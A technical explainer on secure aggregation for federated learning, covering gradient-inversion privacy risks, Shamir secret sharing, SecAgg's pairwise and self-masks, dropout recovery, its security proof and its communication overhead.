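# Secure aggregation for federated learning: secret-sharing protocols and their communication cost

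## What is secure aggregation, and what problem does it solve?

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a server add up vectors from many parties without seeing any one party's vector. Its main use is federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared machine-learning model while keeping their data on their own phones or inside their own hospitals and banks. Each client trains a copy of the model locally and sends the server only an update, which is a vector of numbers recording how much local training changed each model parameter. Because an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it, secure aggregation lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones.

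The best-known protocol, SecAgg, came from Google. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, using the example of a model that learns to predict the next word of a text message from messages people would rather not upload. Most later work either improves on SecAgg or reacts against it.

### One round of federated averaging

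The standard training loop is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to a sample of clients. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples. It splits them into small batches, and for each batch it computes the gradient (how the model's error changes as each parameter changes) and moves every parameter a little way downhill. With batches of size $B$ and $E$ passes over the data, that makes $E n_k / B$ steps. The client ends up with its own parameters $w_t^k$ and sends back the update $x_k = w_t^k - w_t$. The server then forms the next model as a weighted average:

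$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k n_k x_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

A client with 300 examples therefore counts three times as much as a client with 100. If every client takes one training step on all its data, its update is the gradient times a constant, and the method is called FedSGD. Many privacy attacks assume this simpler case.

What a protocol can require of its clients depends heavily on who they are. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations that run servers on stable connections and stay available throughout training. There may be only two of them, but more often there are dozens or hundreds, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021). In cross-device learning, the clients are phones and similar devices. There can be more than a million of them, and a given phone may take part in only one round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) reports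 that 5% or more of the clients in a cross-device round typically fail or drop out, and that communication is often the bottleneck because clients typically connect over wi-fi or something slower.

Even a 5% dropout rate rules out any protocol that needs every participant to finish. If 100 phones each drop out independently at that rate, all 100 finish in about six rounds out of every thousand.

### What one update gives away

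Each client computes its update from private data, and the server knows every other input to that calculation, including the model. The server can therefore try to work backwards from the update to the data.

A client's model update can directly reveal which words are in its text. Many language models keep a separate row of input parameters for each word in their vocabulary, and a row changes only if its word occurs in the client's text. Anyone who sees which rows changed can therefore list the words. Bonawitz and colleagues gave the recovery of individual typed words as a reason for their protocol.

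A server can also recover whole training examples from a gradient with simple algebra. A neuron in the first layer of a network computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from an input $x$ and passes the result on only if it is positive. When only one example in the batch activates this neuron, the gradient is $c\,x$ for the weights $w$ and $c$ for the bias $b$, where $c$ is an unknown number. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$ exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) applies this step repeatedly. Subtracting a recovered example's contribution from the gradient leaves another neuron with only one example, which can then be recovered the same way. A server that only observed the gradient recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. However, the network had just two layers, the first of them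 fully connected, and image classifiers in practical use rarely start with a fully connected layer.

Text models in practical use are harder to wave away. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, attacked Gemma-3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters. They took short passages from Wikipedia, computed the gradient that a client would get by training on them, and gave the attacker that gradient and the model. The attack rests on the fact that the gradient of one of the model's attention matrices factors as

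$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error, $Q = Z W_Q$, and each row of $Z$ is the model's internal vector for one token (a word or piece of a word) of the private text. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of those private vectors. As long as the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, the columns span only a thin slice of the whole space, and the true vectors lie in it. The attacker goes through the text position by position, looking for the token whose vectors lie closest to the slice at each of 15 layers.

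The reconstruction works very well on short texts. For a single passage of 16 tokens, it scored 98.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many tokens two texts share. For eight passages together, it scored 92.2. The researchers also added random noise to the gradient, at a level that barely hurt the model's accuracy after fine-tuning. This lowered the score to 71.1 for one passage and 19.4 for eight, so light noise protected the larger batch much more than the single passage.

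Both of these attacks used a single gradient, but a client in federated averaging returns the accumulated result of many steps. The server sees only the starting and final parameters. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, tested whether this protects the client's data, using small image networks. Their attacker starts with random noise in place of the private images and guesses a curved path between the two known sets of parameters. It computes the gradient that the fake images would produce at seven points along the path, averages them, and keeps adjusting the images and the curve until the average points in the same direction as the real update.

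After 100 local steps on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, the reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.5 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 5% of the brightness range. After 250 steps, the ratio fell to 23.2 decibels, or an error of about 7%. An older attack that assumes a single step reached only 15.0 decibels after 100 steps and 12.3 after 250. More local training therefore made the reconstructions less accurate, but much of the image could still be recovered after 250 steps.

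*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) makes a serious case that private images are hard to reconstruct from model updates in practice. The team tested updates from modern image classifiers and object detectors, and gave the attacker the correct labels. They still concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations", even when the client trains on one image at a time. Most of them work at Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning vendor, so they have a stake in the answer, but a test that favours the attacker is the right way to support their conclusion. That conclusion covers only images, and it assumes that the server does not alter the model and that the attacker has no trained generator of plausible images to fill in missing details.

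These results are mostly consistent. Small or simple networks leak badly, and modern vision networks seem to leak much less. However, a modern language model fine-tuned on a few short texts leaks nearly everything.

This uncertainty causes problems in practice. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project did not get an extension. A hospital cannot easily prove that no such attack exists, let alone that nobody will invent one later. It is simpler to prevent the server from seeing individual updates.

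### What the server learns instead

The averaging formula requires only two totals, $\sum n_k x_k$ and $\sum n_k$, not the individual updates. Secure aggregation gives the server totals like these while hiding the individual terms.

"Hides" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the server pools everything it sees with a group of fewer than $t$ clients, where $t$ is a threshold fixed in advance. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a simulator, given only the group's own inputs and the sum of the other surviving clients' inputs, could fake all of those messages so well that no feasible computation could tell them from the real ones. The real messages therefore contain nothing useful beyond the sum, since anything the group could work out from them it could also work out from the fakes. If fewer than $t$ clients survive long enough to send their masked updates, the server does not even get the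 sum.

A protocol that can only add is enough to compute a weighted average. Each client multiplies its update $x_k$ by its number of examples $n_k$, appends $n_k$ as one more coordinate, and submits the vector $(n_k x_k,\; n_k)$. Suppose one client has 10 examples and an update of 0.5 in some coordinate, and another has 30 examples and an update of 0.2. They submit $(5, 10)$ and $(6, 30)$. The server receives only the sum, $(11, 40)$, and divides 11 by 40 to get the weighted average, 0.275. It learns that the clients have 40 examples in total, but not how many each has. This method adds one number to a vector that may have millions.

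Combining clients' updates does help hide their data. In a small experiment with hand-drawn sketches, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, had a server estimate how many drawings of each kind were used to produce an update. It was right 87.5% of the time for one client and 75.0% for an average over five or ten, compared with 80.0% for blind guessing. But secure aggregation doesn't hide the sum of the updates, which can also leak data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed an attack that secure aggregation does not prevent, in which an ordinary client used only the averaged update to recover, word for word, 100 of the 128 sentences that four other clients had trained on.

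### Integers that wrap around

Updates consist of real numbers, but the cryptography needs integers because real numbers are hard to hide. If a client adds a random number between 0 and 100 to its value and the result is 100.9, the value must have been at least 0.9. Integers modulo $R$, where counting starts again at 0 after $R - 1$, avoid this leak. If the client adds a random integer chosen uniformly from all $R$ possibilities, the result is also uniform, whatever the original value was.

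So each client first converts its values to integers by scaling and rounding. Suppose every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and the clients keep two decimal places. Then 0.237 becomes 24, and −0.237 becomes −24, which is $R - 24$ modulo $R$. The rounding error is at most 0.005 per client and coordinate. The modulus $R$ has to be large enough for the whole sum. With 1,000 clients, the total can lie between −100,000 and 100,000, so $R$ must be at least 200,001. With a smaller $R$, some totals would wrap around and the server would decode them incorrectly. If each client also multiplies its update by its number of examples, up to 50, $R$ must be about fifty times larger.

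The loss of precision hardly matters in practice. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), a protocol from Samsung and a Greek research institute, reports negligible damage to the model with a modulus of $2^{32}$ or more.

### Splitting a secret

Secret sharing splits a value into shares so that enough of them together reconstruct it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. The simplest kind is additive sharing. To share the secret 7 among three people modulo 31, we pick two shares at random, say 12 and 20, and choose the third so that all three sum to 7 modulo 31. The third share is 6, because $12 + 20 + 6 = 38$, which is 7 modulo 31. Any two of the shares are random numbers that reveal nothing about the secret.

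Additive shares are useful here because adding the shares of two secrets gives shares of their sum. Suppose a second person splits the secret 9 into the shares 25, 4 and 11. Each of the three holders adds their two shares, which gives 6, 24 and 17 (modulo 31). These total 47, which is 16 modulo 31, and $7 + 9 = 16$. The holders have computed the sum of two secrets that none of them knows. However, the result can't be recovered unless all three holders report back, which makes the scheme unsuitable for phones.

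Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme fixes this with polynomials. To share a secret $s$ among $n$ people so that any $t$ of them can rebuild it, the secret's holder chooses a random polynomial of degree $t - 1$ whose constant term is $s$, and gives person $i$ the polynomial's value at $x = i$. The arithmetic is modulo a prime so that division works. When $t = 2$, the polynomial is a straight line, which any two shares determine.

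Take the secret 7 again, modulo 31, with the random slope 3. The polynomial is $f(x) = 7 + 3x$ and the shares are

$$f(1) = 10, \quad f(2) = 13, \quad f(3) = 16.$$

Suppose the second person disappears. The first and third hold the points $(1, 10)$ and $(3, 16)$. The line through these points has slope $(16 - 10)/(3 - 1) = 3$, so its value at $x = 0$ is $10 - 3 = 7$.

For larger thresholds the same job takes a general formula, Lagrange interpolation, which writes the secret as a weighted sum of the shares:

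$$s = \sum_i f(x_i) \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{x_j}{x_j - x_i}$$

For the points at 1 and 3, the weights are $3/2$ and $-1/2$. Modulo 31, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 16 (since $2 \times 16 = 32 \equiv 1$), so the weights become 17 and 15. The weighted sum is $10 \times 17 + 16 \times 15 = 410 = 13 \times 31 + 7$, which is 7 modulo 31, as expected.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone holds only the value 10 at $x = 1$. For each possible secret from 0 to 30, exactly one slope produces that value. All 31 slopes were equally likely, so the share does not make any secret more likely than it was before. Shamir shares can also be added like additive shares, because the sum of two polynomials is a polynomial whose constant term is the sum of the secrets.

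The drawback of Shamir sharing is that each share is as long as the secret, so a client that shared a whole update with 100 others would send 100 vectors as long as the update. SecAgg clients share short keys instead, so they need a way to expand a short key into a mask as long as the update.

### Long masks from short keys

Key agreement lets two parties agree on a shared secret even if an eavesdropper reads every message between them. Phones need this because they generally cannot contact each other directly, so all their messages go through the server. SecAgg uses the Diffie–Hellman method, in which everyone knows a number $g$ and a modulus. One client picks a secret $a$ and publishes $g^a$, and the other picks a secret $b$ and publishes $g^b$. Each then raises the other's published number to the power of its own secret, and both get $g^{ab}$.

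For example, let $g = 3$ and the modulus be 31. The first client picks 4 and publishes $3^4 = 81$, which is 19 modulo 31. The second picks 5 and publishes $3^5 = 243$, which is 26. The first computes $26^4$ and the second $19^5$, and both get 5. The server has seen 19 and 26, and with numbers this small it could find the secrets by trying them all. In the very large groups that real systems use, nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Finally, the clients put the result through a hash function to get a string that looks uniformly random.

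A pseudorandom generator then stretches this string, the seed, into a vector of any length with entries between 0 and $R - 1$. The same seed always gives the same vector, and no feasible computation can distinguish the vector from truly random numbers without the seed. A mask for a million parameters at 32 bits each is 4 megabytes, but two clients can agree on it by agreeing on a 32-byte seed. If one client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, the mask cancels in the sum. SecAgg builds on this cancellation.

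### Who might misbehave

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, for example by sending false messages or inventing fake clients. Collusion means that several parties, often the server and some of the clients, pool what they know. A dropout is a client that starts a round but stops responding before the end, usually because it lost its connection.

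The threshold $t$ must be higher than the number of colluding clients, or they could rebuild other clients' secrets from their own shares. It also cannot exceed the number of clients that finish the round, or too few shares would remain to rebuild any secret. With 100 clients, of whom 5 collude and 20 drop out, any $t$ from 6 to 80 works if the server is honest-but-curious. A malicious server can lie about which clients have dropped out, which makes the lower part of that range unsafe.

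## How do masks and secret shares hide one client's update?

In SecAgg, each client adds random-looking numbers to its update before sending it, and the clients choose these numbers so that they cancel when the server adds up all the updates. Most of the protocol deals with clients that drop out partway through, and it is easiest to follow as a series of repairs to a simpler design. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google (2016) first presented it this way in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, starting with a bare masking scheme called Protocol 0 and working up to Protocol 4.

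### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 64. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number from 0 to 63, called a pairwise mask. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 20, clients 1 and 3 on 41, and clients 2 and 3 on 33. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the higher-numbered client subtracts it:

$$7 + 20 + 41 = 68 \equiv 4$$
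$$12 - 20 + 33 = 25$$
$$5 - 41 - 33 = -69 \equiv 59$$

The server receives 4, 25 and 59. They add up to 88, which is 24 modulo 64, the same as $7 + 12 + 5$. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. A real update has many coordinates, and the clients mask each one with fresh random numbers.

This trick comes from research on anonymous messages. In *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, Chaum (1988) imagined three cryptographers who learn that someone has arranged to pay their dinner bill anonymously. They want to know whether the payer is one of them or the US National Security Agency, without revealing which of them it is if it is one of them. Each pair flips a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they see are the same or different, but a payer announces the opposite. If the number of "different" announcements is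 odd, one of the three is paying.

The coins are pairwise masks modulo 2. Each coin affects two announcements, so it cancels in the total, leaving the sum of the inputs, where a payer's input is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the basic dining-cryptographers network is a special case of secure aggregation in which every participant but one has an input of zero.

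### One short key instead of many long masks

Exchanging whole masks would take far too much data. In a group of 100, each client would exchange 99 masks, or nearly 400 megabytes, to protect one 4-megabyte update.

The clients therefore use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to get a short seed for each pair, and expand the seeds into masks. Each client picks one secret masking key and publishes the matching public key through the server. It then combines its secret key with each of the other 99 clients' public keys to get a different seed for each partner.

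Chaum had already suggested both steps, and smart electricity meters were an early use for them. Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss (2011), in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, wanted a supplier to learn the total consumption of a group of homes but not that of any one home. In the protocol with the lowest overhead of their four, each meter derives a Diffie–Hellman key with every other meter and hashes each key with the current reading's number. It adds or subtracts each hash according to its place in the order of meters, adds its own reading, and sends the total modulo $2^{32}$, which takes four bytes.

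The hash includes the reading's sequence number so that the masks change every time. If a meter used the same masks twice, the supplier could subtract one masked reading from the other and learn exactly how much the household's consumption changed. Similarly, if a client reused its masks, the server could learn the exact difference between two of its model updates.

### When a client disappears

Suppose client 3 loses its connection before sending anything. The two masked values the server has, 4 and 25, add up to 29, but the inputs behind them add up to only 19. The extra 10 comes from the masks that client 3 would have subtracted, since $41 + 33 = 74 \equiv 10$. The server doesn't know these masks, so it can't correct the sum, and even with a thousand clients, one dropout would make the result useless.

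Dining-cryptographers networks have the same weakness. Their great attraction, according to Golle and Juels (2004) in *Dining Cryptographers Revisited*, is that once the keys are in place, everyone can publish in a single round without talking to anyone else. But a malicious participant can easily block the messages, and according to Bonawitz and colleagues, if even one participant quits early, everyone must start again.

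The server could request the seeds that the surviving clients shared with client 3, then compute the leftover masks and subtract them. But if another client dropped out before responding, the server would have to request the seeds shared with that client too, and someone else might drop out in the meantime. In the worst case, this takes as many rounds as there are clients.

SecAgg handles dropouts by having clients back up their secret masking keys. Before anyone sends a masked update, each client splits its key with Shamir's scheme and gives every other client one share. If a client later disappears, any $t$ of the others can send the server their shares of its key, and the server rebuilds it.

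The server needs only the masking key, because it already has everyone's public keys. In the small Diffie–Hellman example with $g = 3$ and modulus 31, one client's secret is 4 and the other's public number is 26. A server that reconstructs the secret 4 can compute $26^4 \equiv 5$, the value the two clients had agreed on. Sharing the key also takes much less data than sharing the seeds. With 100 clients, each client sends 99 shares of one key, while sharing all 99 seeds separately would require 9,801 shares.

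In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir intended his scheme to protect keys. A single copy of a key is easy to lose and extra copies make it easier to steal, but splitting the key into shares avoids both problems.

### The message that arrives late

Unfortunately, this repair can expose a client. The server can't distinguish a client that has disappeared from one with a slow connection, so it has to stop waiting at some point. Suppose it gives up on client 3, collects the shares, rebuilds client 3's masking key and computes the masks 41 and 33. Then client 3's message arrives after all, with the value 59. The server can add the masks back:

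$$59 + 41 + 33 = 133 \equiv 5$$

The server now has client 3's private input, even though everybody followed the protocol. A dishonest server could do the same without a slow connection, by receiving client 3's value on time and telling the others that client 3 had dropped out.

*DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012) had already addressed this problem in another scheme for electricity meters. Its meters also use pairwise masks from Diffie–Hellman keys, and the supplier can ask for the masks of any meter that fails to respond. To stop the supplier from unmasking a meter that did respond, each meter also adds a secret random number to its reading. In a second round, the meter sends only the sum of this number and the masks it shares with any missing meters. The supplier can subtract these sums from its total, but it never sees the secret numbers by themselves.

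Bonawitz and colleagues call this scheme and a later modification of it the work closest to their own. The scheme has two drawbacks for federated learning. Only the meter knows its secret number, so if it fails between the two rounds, nobody can finish the calculation. Acs and Castelluccia thought such a failure very unlikely, which is reasonable for a fixed meter but not for a phone. The second reply is also as long as the original data, which hardly matters for one meter reading but means uploading a second full-length vector for a model update.

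The scheme also relies on the supplier not knowing which meters share masks. If it knew all of one meter's partners, it could claim that they had all failed. The meter would then reply with the sum of its masks and its secret number, and the supplier could subtract that sum to get the reading.

### The self-mask

SecAgg keeps the extra random number but makes it recoverable. Each client $i$ picks a random seed $b_i$ and expands it into a vector as long as the update, called the self-mask. It gives every other client a Shamir share of $b_i$ along with the share of its masking key. The client then sends the server

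$$y_i = x_i + F(b_i) + \sum_{j > i} F(s_{i,j}) - \sum_{j < i} F(s_{i,j}) \pmod R$$

where $x_i$ is the update as a vector of integers, $s_{i,j}$ is the seed that clients $i$ and $j$ share, and $F$ is the pseudorandom generator. The choice of who adds and who subtracts is arbitrary. Bonawitz and colleagues have the lower-numbered client add in their explanation and subtract in their formal description, and both work as long as all the clients do the same.

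For each client, the server now requests shares of one of two secrets. If the client's masked update arrived in time, the server requests the other clients' shares of $b_i$ and uses them to remove the self-mask. The pairwise masks cancel in the sum. If the update did not arrive, the server requests shares of the client's masking key and uses them to remove the leftover pairwise masks from the other clients' updates.

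An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for any one peer. With $t$ shares of each kind, the server could compute and subtract every mask on that peer's update, exposing it. The server instead recovers only the self-mask if the update counts toward the sum, or only the pairwise masks if it treats the peer as dropped, so the other kind of mask still hides the update.

Here are the same three clients again, with self-masks 50, 9 and 17:

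| Client | Input | Pairwise masks | Self-mask | Total | Value sent (modulo 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +20, +41 | +50 | 118 | 54 |
| 2 | 12 | −20, +33 | +9 | 34 | 34 |
| 3 | 5 | −41, −33 | +17 | −52 | 12 |

If all three values arrive, they add up to 100, which is 36 modulo 64. The clients send their shares of the three self-mask seeds, and the server computes $50 + 9 + 17 = 76 \equiv 12$. It then subtracts this from 36 to get the correct sum, $36 - 12 = 24$.

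Now let client 3 disappear before it sends its value, and let the threshold be 2. The server has 54 and 34, which add up to 88, or 24 modulo 64. (This matches the previous answer only by coincidence.) Clients 1 and 2 send shares of each other's self-mask seeds and of client 3's masking key. Each also supplies the share of its own seed that it kept. The server removes the two self-masks, and then the two masks left over from client 3:

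$$24 - (50 + 9) = -35 \equiv 29$$
$$29 - (41 + 33) = -45 \equiv 19$$

The result is the correct sum, $7 + 12$. The server now has four of the six masks but still can't recover either input. Removing the known masks from client 1's value leaves $54 - 50 - 41 \equiv 27$, which is 7 plus the unknown mask 20. Client 2's value becomes $34 - 9 - 33 \equiv 56$, which is 12 minus the same mask.

If client 3's masked value of 12 arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks and get $12 + 41 + 33 = 86 \equiv 22 \pmod{64}$, which is client 3's input of 5 plus its self-mask of 17. The other clients have already released their shares of client 3's masking key, so they will not release their shares of its self-mask seed. Without that seed, any input from 0 to 63 could have produced the 22, so the late message reveals nothing about client 3's input.

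### The rounds in order

The server relays all the messages, which go as follows in the full protocol:

| Round | Each client sends | The server sends back |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Advertise keys | Two public keys, one for masking and one for encryption | Everyone's public keys |
| 1. Share keys | For every other client, an encrypted message with one share of its masking key and one share of its self-mask seed | The encrypted messages addressed to each client |
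| 2. Send masked input | Its masked update | The list of clients whose updates arrived |
| 3. Consistency check | Its signature on that list | The signatures of the other clients |
| 4. Unmask | A share of the self-mask seed for each client on the list, and a share of the masking key for each client that dropped out after round 1 | Nothing |

After the last round, the server reconstructs the secrets and removes the remaining masks, leaving the sum of the clients' updates. If fewer than $t$ clients respond in any round, the server aborts the protocol.

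Each client needs separate key pairs for masking and encryption because the server may reconstruct the masking key. All the encrypted shares pass through the server, which could keep copies. If a client used one key for both purposes and seemed to drop out, the server could rebuild that key and decrypt every share the client had sent to others, including the shares of its self-mask seed. With both the key and the seed, the server could unmask the client's update if it arrived late.

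The effect of a client dropping out depends on when it leaves. If it leaves before its shares reach the server in round 1, the other clients leave it out of their masks and no repair is needed. If it leaves after that but before sending its masked update, the server has to rebuild its masking key. If it leaves after sending its masked update, the update still counts, because the other clients hold shares of its self-mask seed.

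The consistency check is needed only against a malicious server, so the honest-but-curious version of SecAgg omits it. Without the check, a server could tell half of the clients that client 3 survived and the other half that it dropped out. Each client would follow the protocol and reveal only one kind of share for client 3, but the server might collect enough of both kinds. In round 3, each client therefore signs the list it received and continues to unmasking only after seeing at least $t$ valid signatures on the same list. The check works only if the threshold is high enough and the server can't forge signatures.

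Recovering from dropouts requires a lot of server computation. For each client whose update arrived, the server expands one seed to get the self-mask. For each client that dropped out, it expands a separate seed for every survivor. With 500 clients and 50 dropouts, the server must compute $50 \times 450 = 22{,}500$ pairwise masks and 450 self-masks. Bonawitz and colleagues measured the computation time with a single-threaded prototype and vectors of 100,000 entries. With 500 clients, the server needed about 2 seconds when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. With 1,000 clients and 30% dropouts, it needed almost seven minutes. Each client's computation took under a second in a group of 500 and barely changed with the number of dropouts.

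Mehmood and colleagues call SecAgg the first practical secure-aggregation protocol. Pairwise masks, seeds from key agreement and the self-mask already existed. SecAgg added a way for any large enough group of remaining clients to remove the right masks, no matter which others had gone offline.

Later systems have kept much of this design. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the masking formula of Flamingo, a newer protocol, as the same sum of an update, a self-mask and pairwise masks. The main difference is that Flamingo's clients keep long-term secrets, which they use to derive new pairwise masks in every round, and share masks only with a chosen set of neighbours. The protocol in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), designed for hospital recordings of brain activity,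 uses both kinds of mask and has the same rule against rebuilding both of a client's secrets. The SecAgg+ software in Flower, an open-source framework whose documentation includes *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, also begins by collecting public keys, then encrypted shares, then masked vectors.

### Why the server learns only the sum

After the unmasking round, the server knows the self-mask of every client whose update it includes in the sum. Only the pairwise masks still hide those updates, so a security proof must show that updates hidden by pairwise masks alone reveal nothing but their sum.

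In the example, the server has the values 4, 25 and 59 after removing the self-masks. Client 1's value still contains the mask it shares with client 3, and client 2's value contains the mask it shares with client 3. These two masks are random and independent, so the first two values are too, whatever the inputs were. The third value is whatever makes the total 24 modulo 64. All $64^2 = 4{,}096$ triples with that total are therefore equally likely.

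This holds for any inputs with the same sum. Suppose the clients had held 10, 10 and 4 instead of 7, 12 and 5. With pairwise masks of 20, 38 and 35, they would have sent

$$10 + 20 + 38 = 68 \equiv 4$$
$$10 - 20 + 35 = 25$$
$$4 - 38 - 35 = -69 \equiv 59$$

which are exactly the same values. In fact, for every set of inputs that adds up to 24, exactly 64 of the possible combinations of masks produce 4, 25 and 59. The server therefore has no reason to prefer one set of inputs to another, however much computing power it has.

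The same argument works for any number of clients, because the masks that one client shares with the others are enough to make all the other clients' values random. Chaum proved this for sums modulo 2, including the case in which only some pairs share keys. If some participants pool their keys, they can learn only one sum for each group of participants still connected by keys the colluders don't have. A participant whose partners all collude is in a group of one and has no protection.

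This argument assumes perfectly random masks, but SecAgg's masks come from a pseudorandom generator seeded from Diffie–Hellman keys. The clients also hold shares of each other's secrets, and some of them may collude with the server. The full proof accounts for all of this by constructing the simulator that the security definition requires. The simulator is given only the colluders' inputs and the sum of the other survivors' inputs.

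Bonawitz and colleagues start from the real messages and turn them into fake ones in a series of small changes, none of which the colluders could notice:

1. The first change concerns the encrypted shares that honest clients send each other. The simulator replaces their contents with zeros. The server forwards these messages but has no key to open them, so it would have to break the key agreement or the encryption to notice.

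2. Next come the honest clients that dropped out before sending their updates. The colluders hold fewer than $t$ shares of each one's self-mask seed, and the honest survivors will not release any more. By the security of Shamir's scheme, the simulator can replace the colluders' shares with shares of zero, and the result looks exactly the same. Nothing else now depends on the seed, so the simulator can replace the self-mask with a truly random vector. An input plus a truly random vector is itself truly random, so the simulator no longer needs that client's input.

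3. For the honest clients whose updates count, the masking keys stay secret. The simulator again swaps the colluders' shares for shares of zero. It then picks one honest survivor and replaces the masks that this client shares with the other honest survivors with truly random vectors. The order matters here. As long as the colluders held real shares of a masking key, the proof could not treat the seeds from that key as unknown.

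4. The masked updates of the honest survivors are now random apart from their sum, by the argument about 4, 25 and 59. The simulator can therefore make up random vectors that have the right sum, without knowing any individual update.

If the colluders could distinguish the real messages from the final fakes, they could detect at least one of these changes and so break Diffie–Hellman key agreement, the encryption or the pseudorandom generator. SecAgg's security therefore rests on standard tools that cryptographers have studied for decades, and the honest-but-curious version needs no new assumption.

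When fewer than $t$ clients send their masked updates, the proof can stop after the second change. The honest clients do not unmask anything, so all their self-masks remain secret and the simulator doesn't need the sum.

The guarantee is stronger against curious clients who collude without the server. They see public keys, encrypted messages, their own shares and lists of who is still present, none of which depend on any other client's update. Only the masked updates do, and those go only to the server. A simulator can therefore run the protocol with zeros in place of the other clients' updates and produce exactly what the curious clients would have seen. This holds for any threshold, and even if all but one of the clients collude.

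The proof of security against the server depends on the threshold and assumes that the server passes on the public keys honestly. A server that substituted its own keys could pose as all of a client's partners, collect every share the client sent, and read its update. To prevent this, the version of the protocol for malicious servers relies on a trusted directory of clients' signing keys.

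## How much more data does it send than plain federated averaging?

With about a thousand clients, a million parameters and 16 bits per parameter, a SecAgg client transfers about 1.7 times as much data as it would need to send the same update unprotected. This ratio, called the expansion factor, is much higher when the model is small, the group is very large, or the clients have already compressed their updates to a few bits per parameter. Bonawitz and colleagues aimed to at most double the traffic, but it more than doubles in one of their three published cases.

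### Counting the bits

Suppose there are $n$ clients, the model has $m$ parameters, and each client rounds its values to $b$ bits. Sending the update unprotected takes $mb$ bits. In the honest-but-curious version of SecAgg, each client's traffic is as follows:

- When the clients advertise keys, it sends two public keys and receives two from each of the other $n - 1$ clients, which makes $2n$ keys.
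- When they share keys, it sends two encrypted shares to each other client and receives two back, which makes $4n - 4$ shares.
- It sends its masked update, which has $m$ values of $\lceil \log_2 R \rceil$ bits each. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
- In the unmasking round it sends $n$ shares, one for each client including itself.

That makes $7n - 4$ keys and shares, and Bonawitz and colleagues count 256 bits for each. The expansion factor is therefore

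$$\frac{256(7n-4) + m\lceil \log_2 R \rceil}{mb}, \qquad R = n(2^b - 1) + 1.$$

The modulus $R$ has this value because the largest $b$-bit number is $2^b - 1$, so the sum can be anything from 0 to $n(2^b - 1)$.

The fraction splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\lceil \log_2 R \rceil}{b} + \frac{256(7n-4)}{mb}$$

Secure aggregation makes each update larger by masking it, and it also requires clients to exchange keys and shares. A client's value fits into $b$ bits, but its mask can be any number from 0 to $R - 1$, a range large enough to hold the sum of all $n$ clients' values. The masked value therefore needs as many bits as that sum, which adds about $\log_2 n$ bits to every parameter.

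With 1,024 clients, $2^{20}$ parameters (about a million) and 16-bit values, $R$ is 67,107,841, just under $2^{26}$. Each masked value therefore takes 26 bits, and the left part is $26/16 = 1.625$. The client also handles 7,164 keys and shares of 32 bytes each, or 229 kilobytes. The unprotected update is 2.1 megabytes, so this adds 0.109, for a total of 1.73. About 85% of the extra data comes from the 10 spare bits in each value, and the rest is cryptographic messages.

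The table gives this case, the other two that Bonawitz and colleagues published, and two more from the same formula:

| Clients | Parameters | Bits per value | Masked update | Keys and shares | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $2^{20}$ | 16 | 1.625 | 0.109 | 1.73 |
| 16,384 | $2^{20}$ | 16 | 1.875 | 1.750 | 3.62 |
| 16,384 | $2^{24}$ | 16 | 1.875 | 0.109 | 1.98 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 16 | 1.625 | 1.146 | 2.77 |
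| 1,024 | $2^{20}$ | 2 | 6.000 | 0.875 | 6.87 |

### What moves the factor

With $n$ clients and $m$ parameters, each sent as a 16-bit value, the keys and shares add roughly $112\,n/m$ times the size of the plain update. Going from 1,024 to 16,384 clients with the same model multiplies this overhead by 16, making it almost as large as the masked update. If the model is also 16 times larger, the relative overhead returns to its original value. For a model with a billion parameters, it would be negligible.

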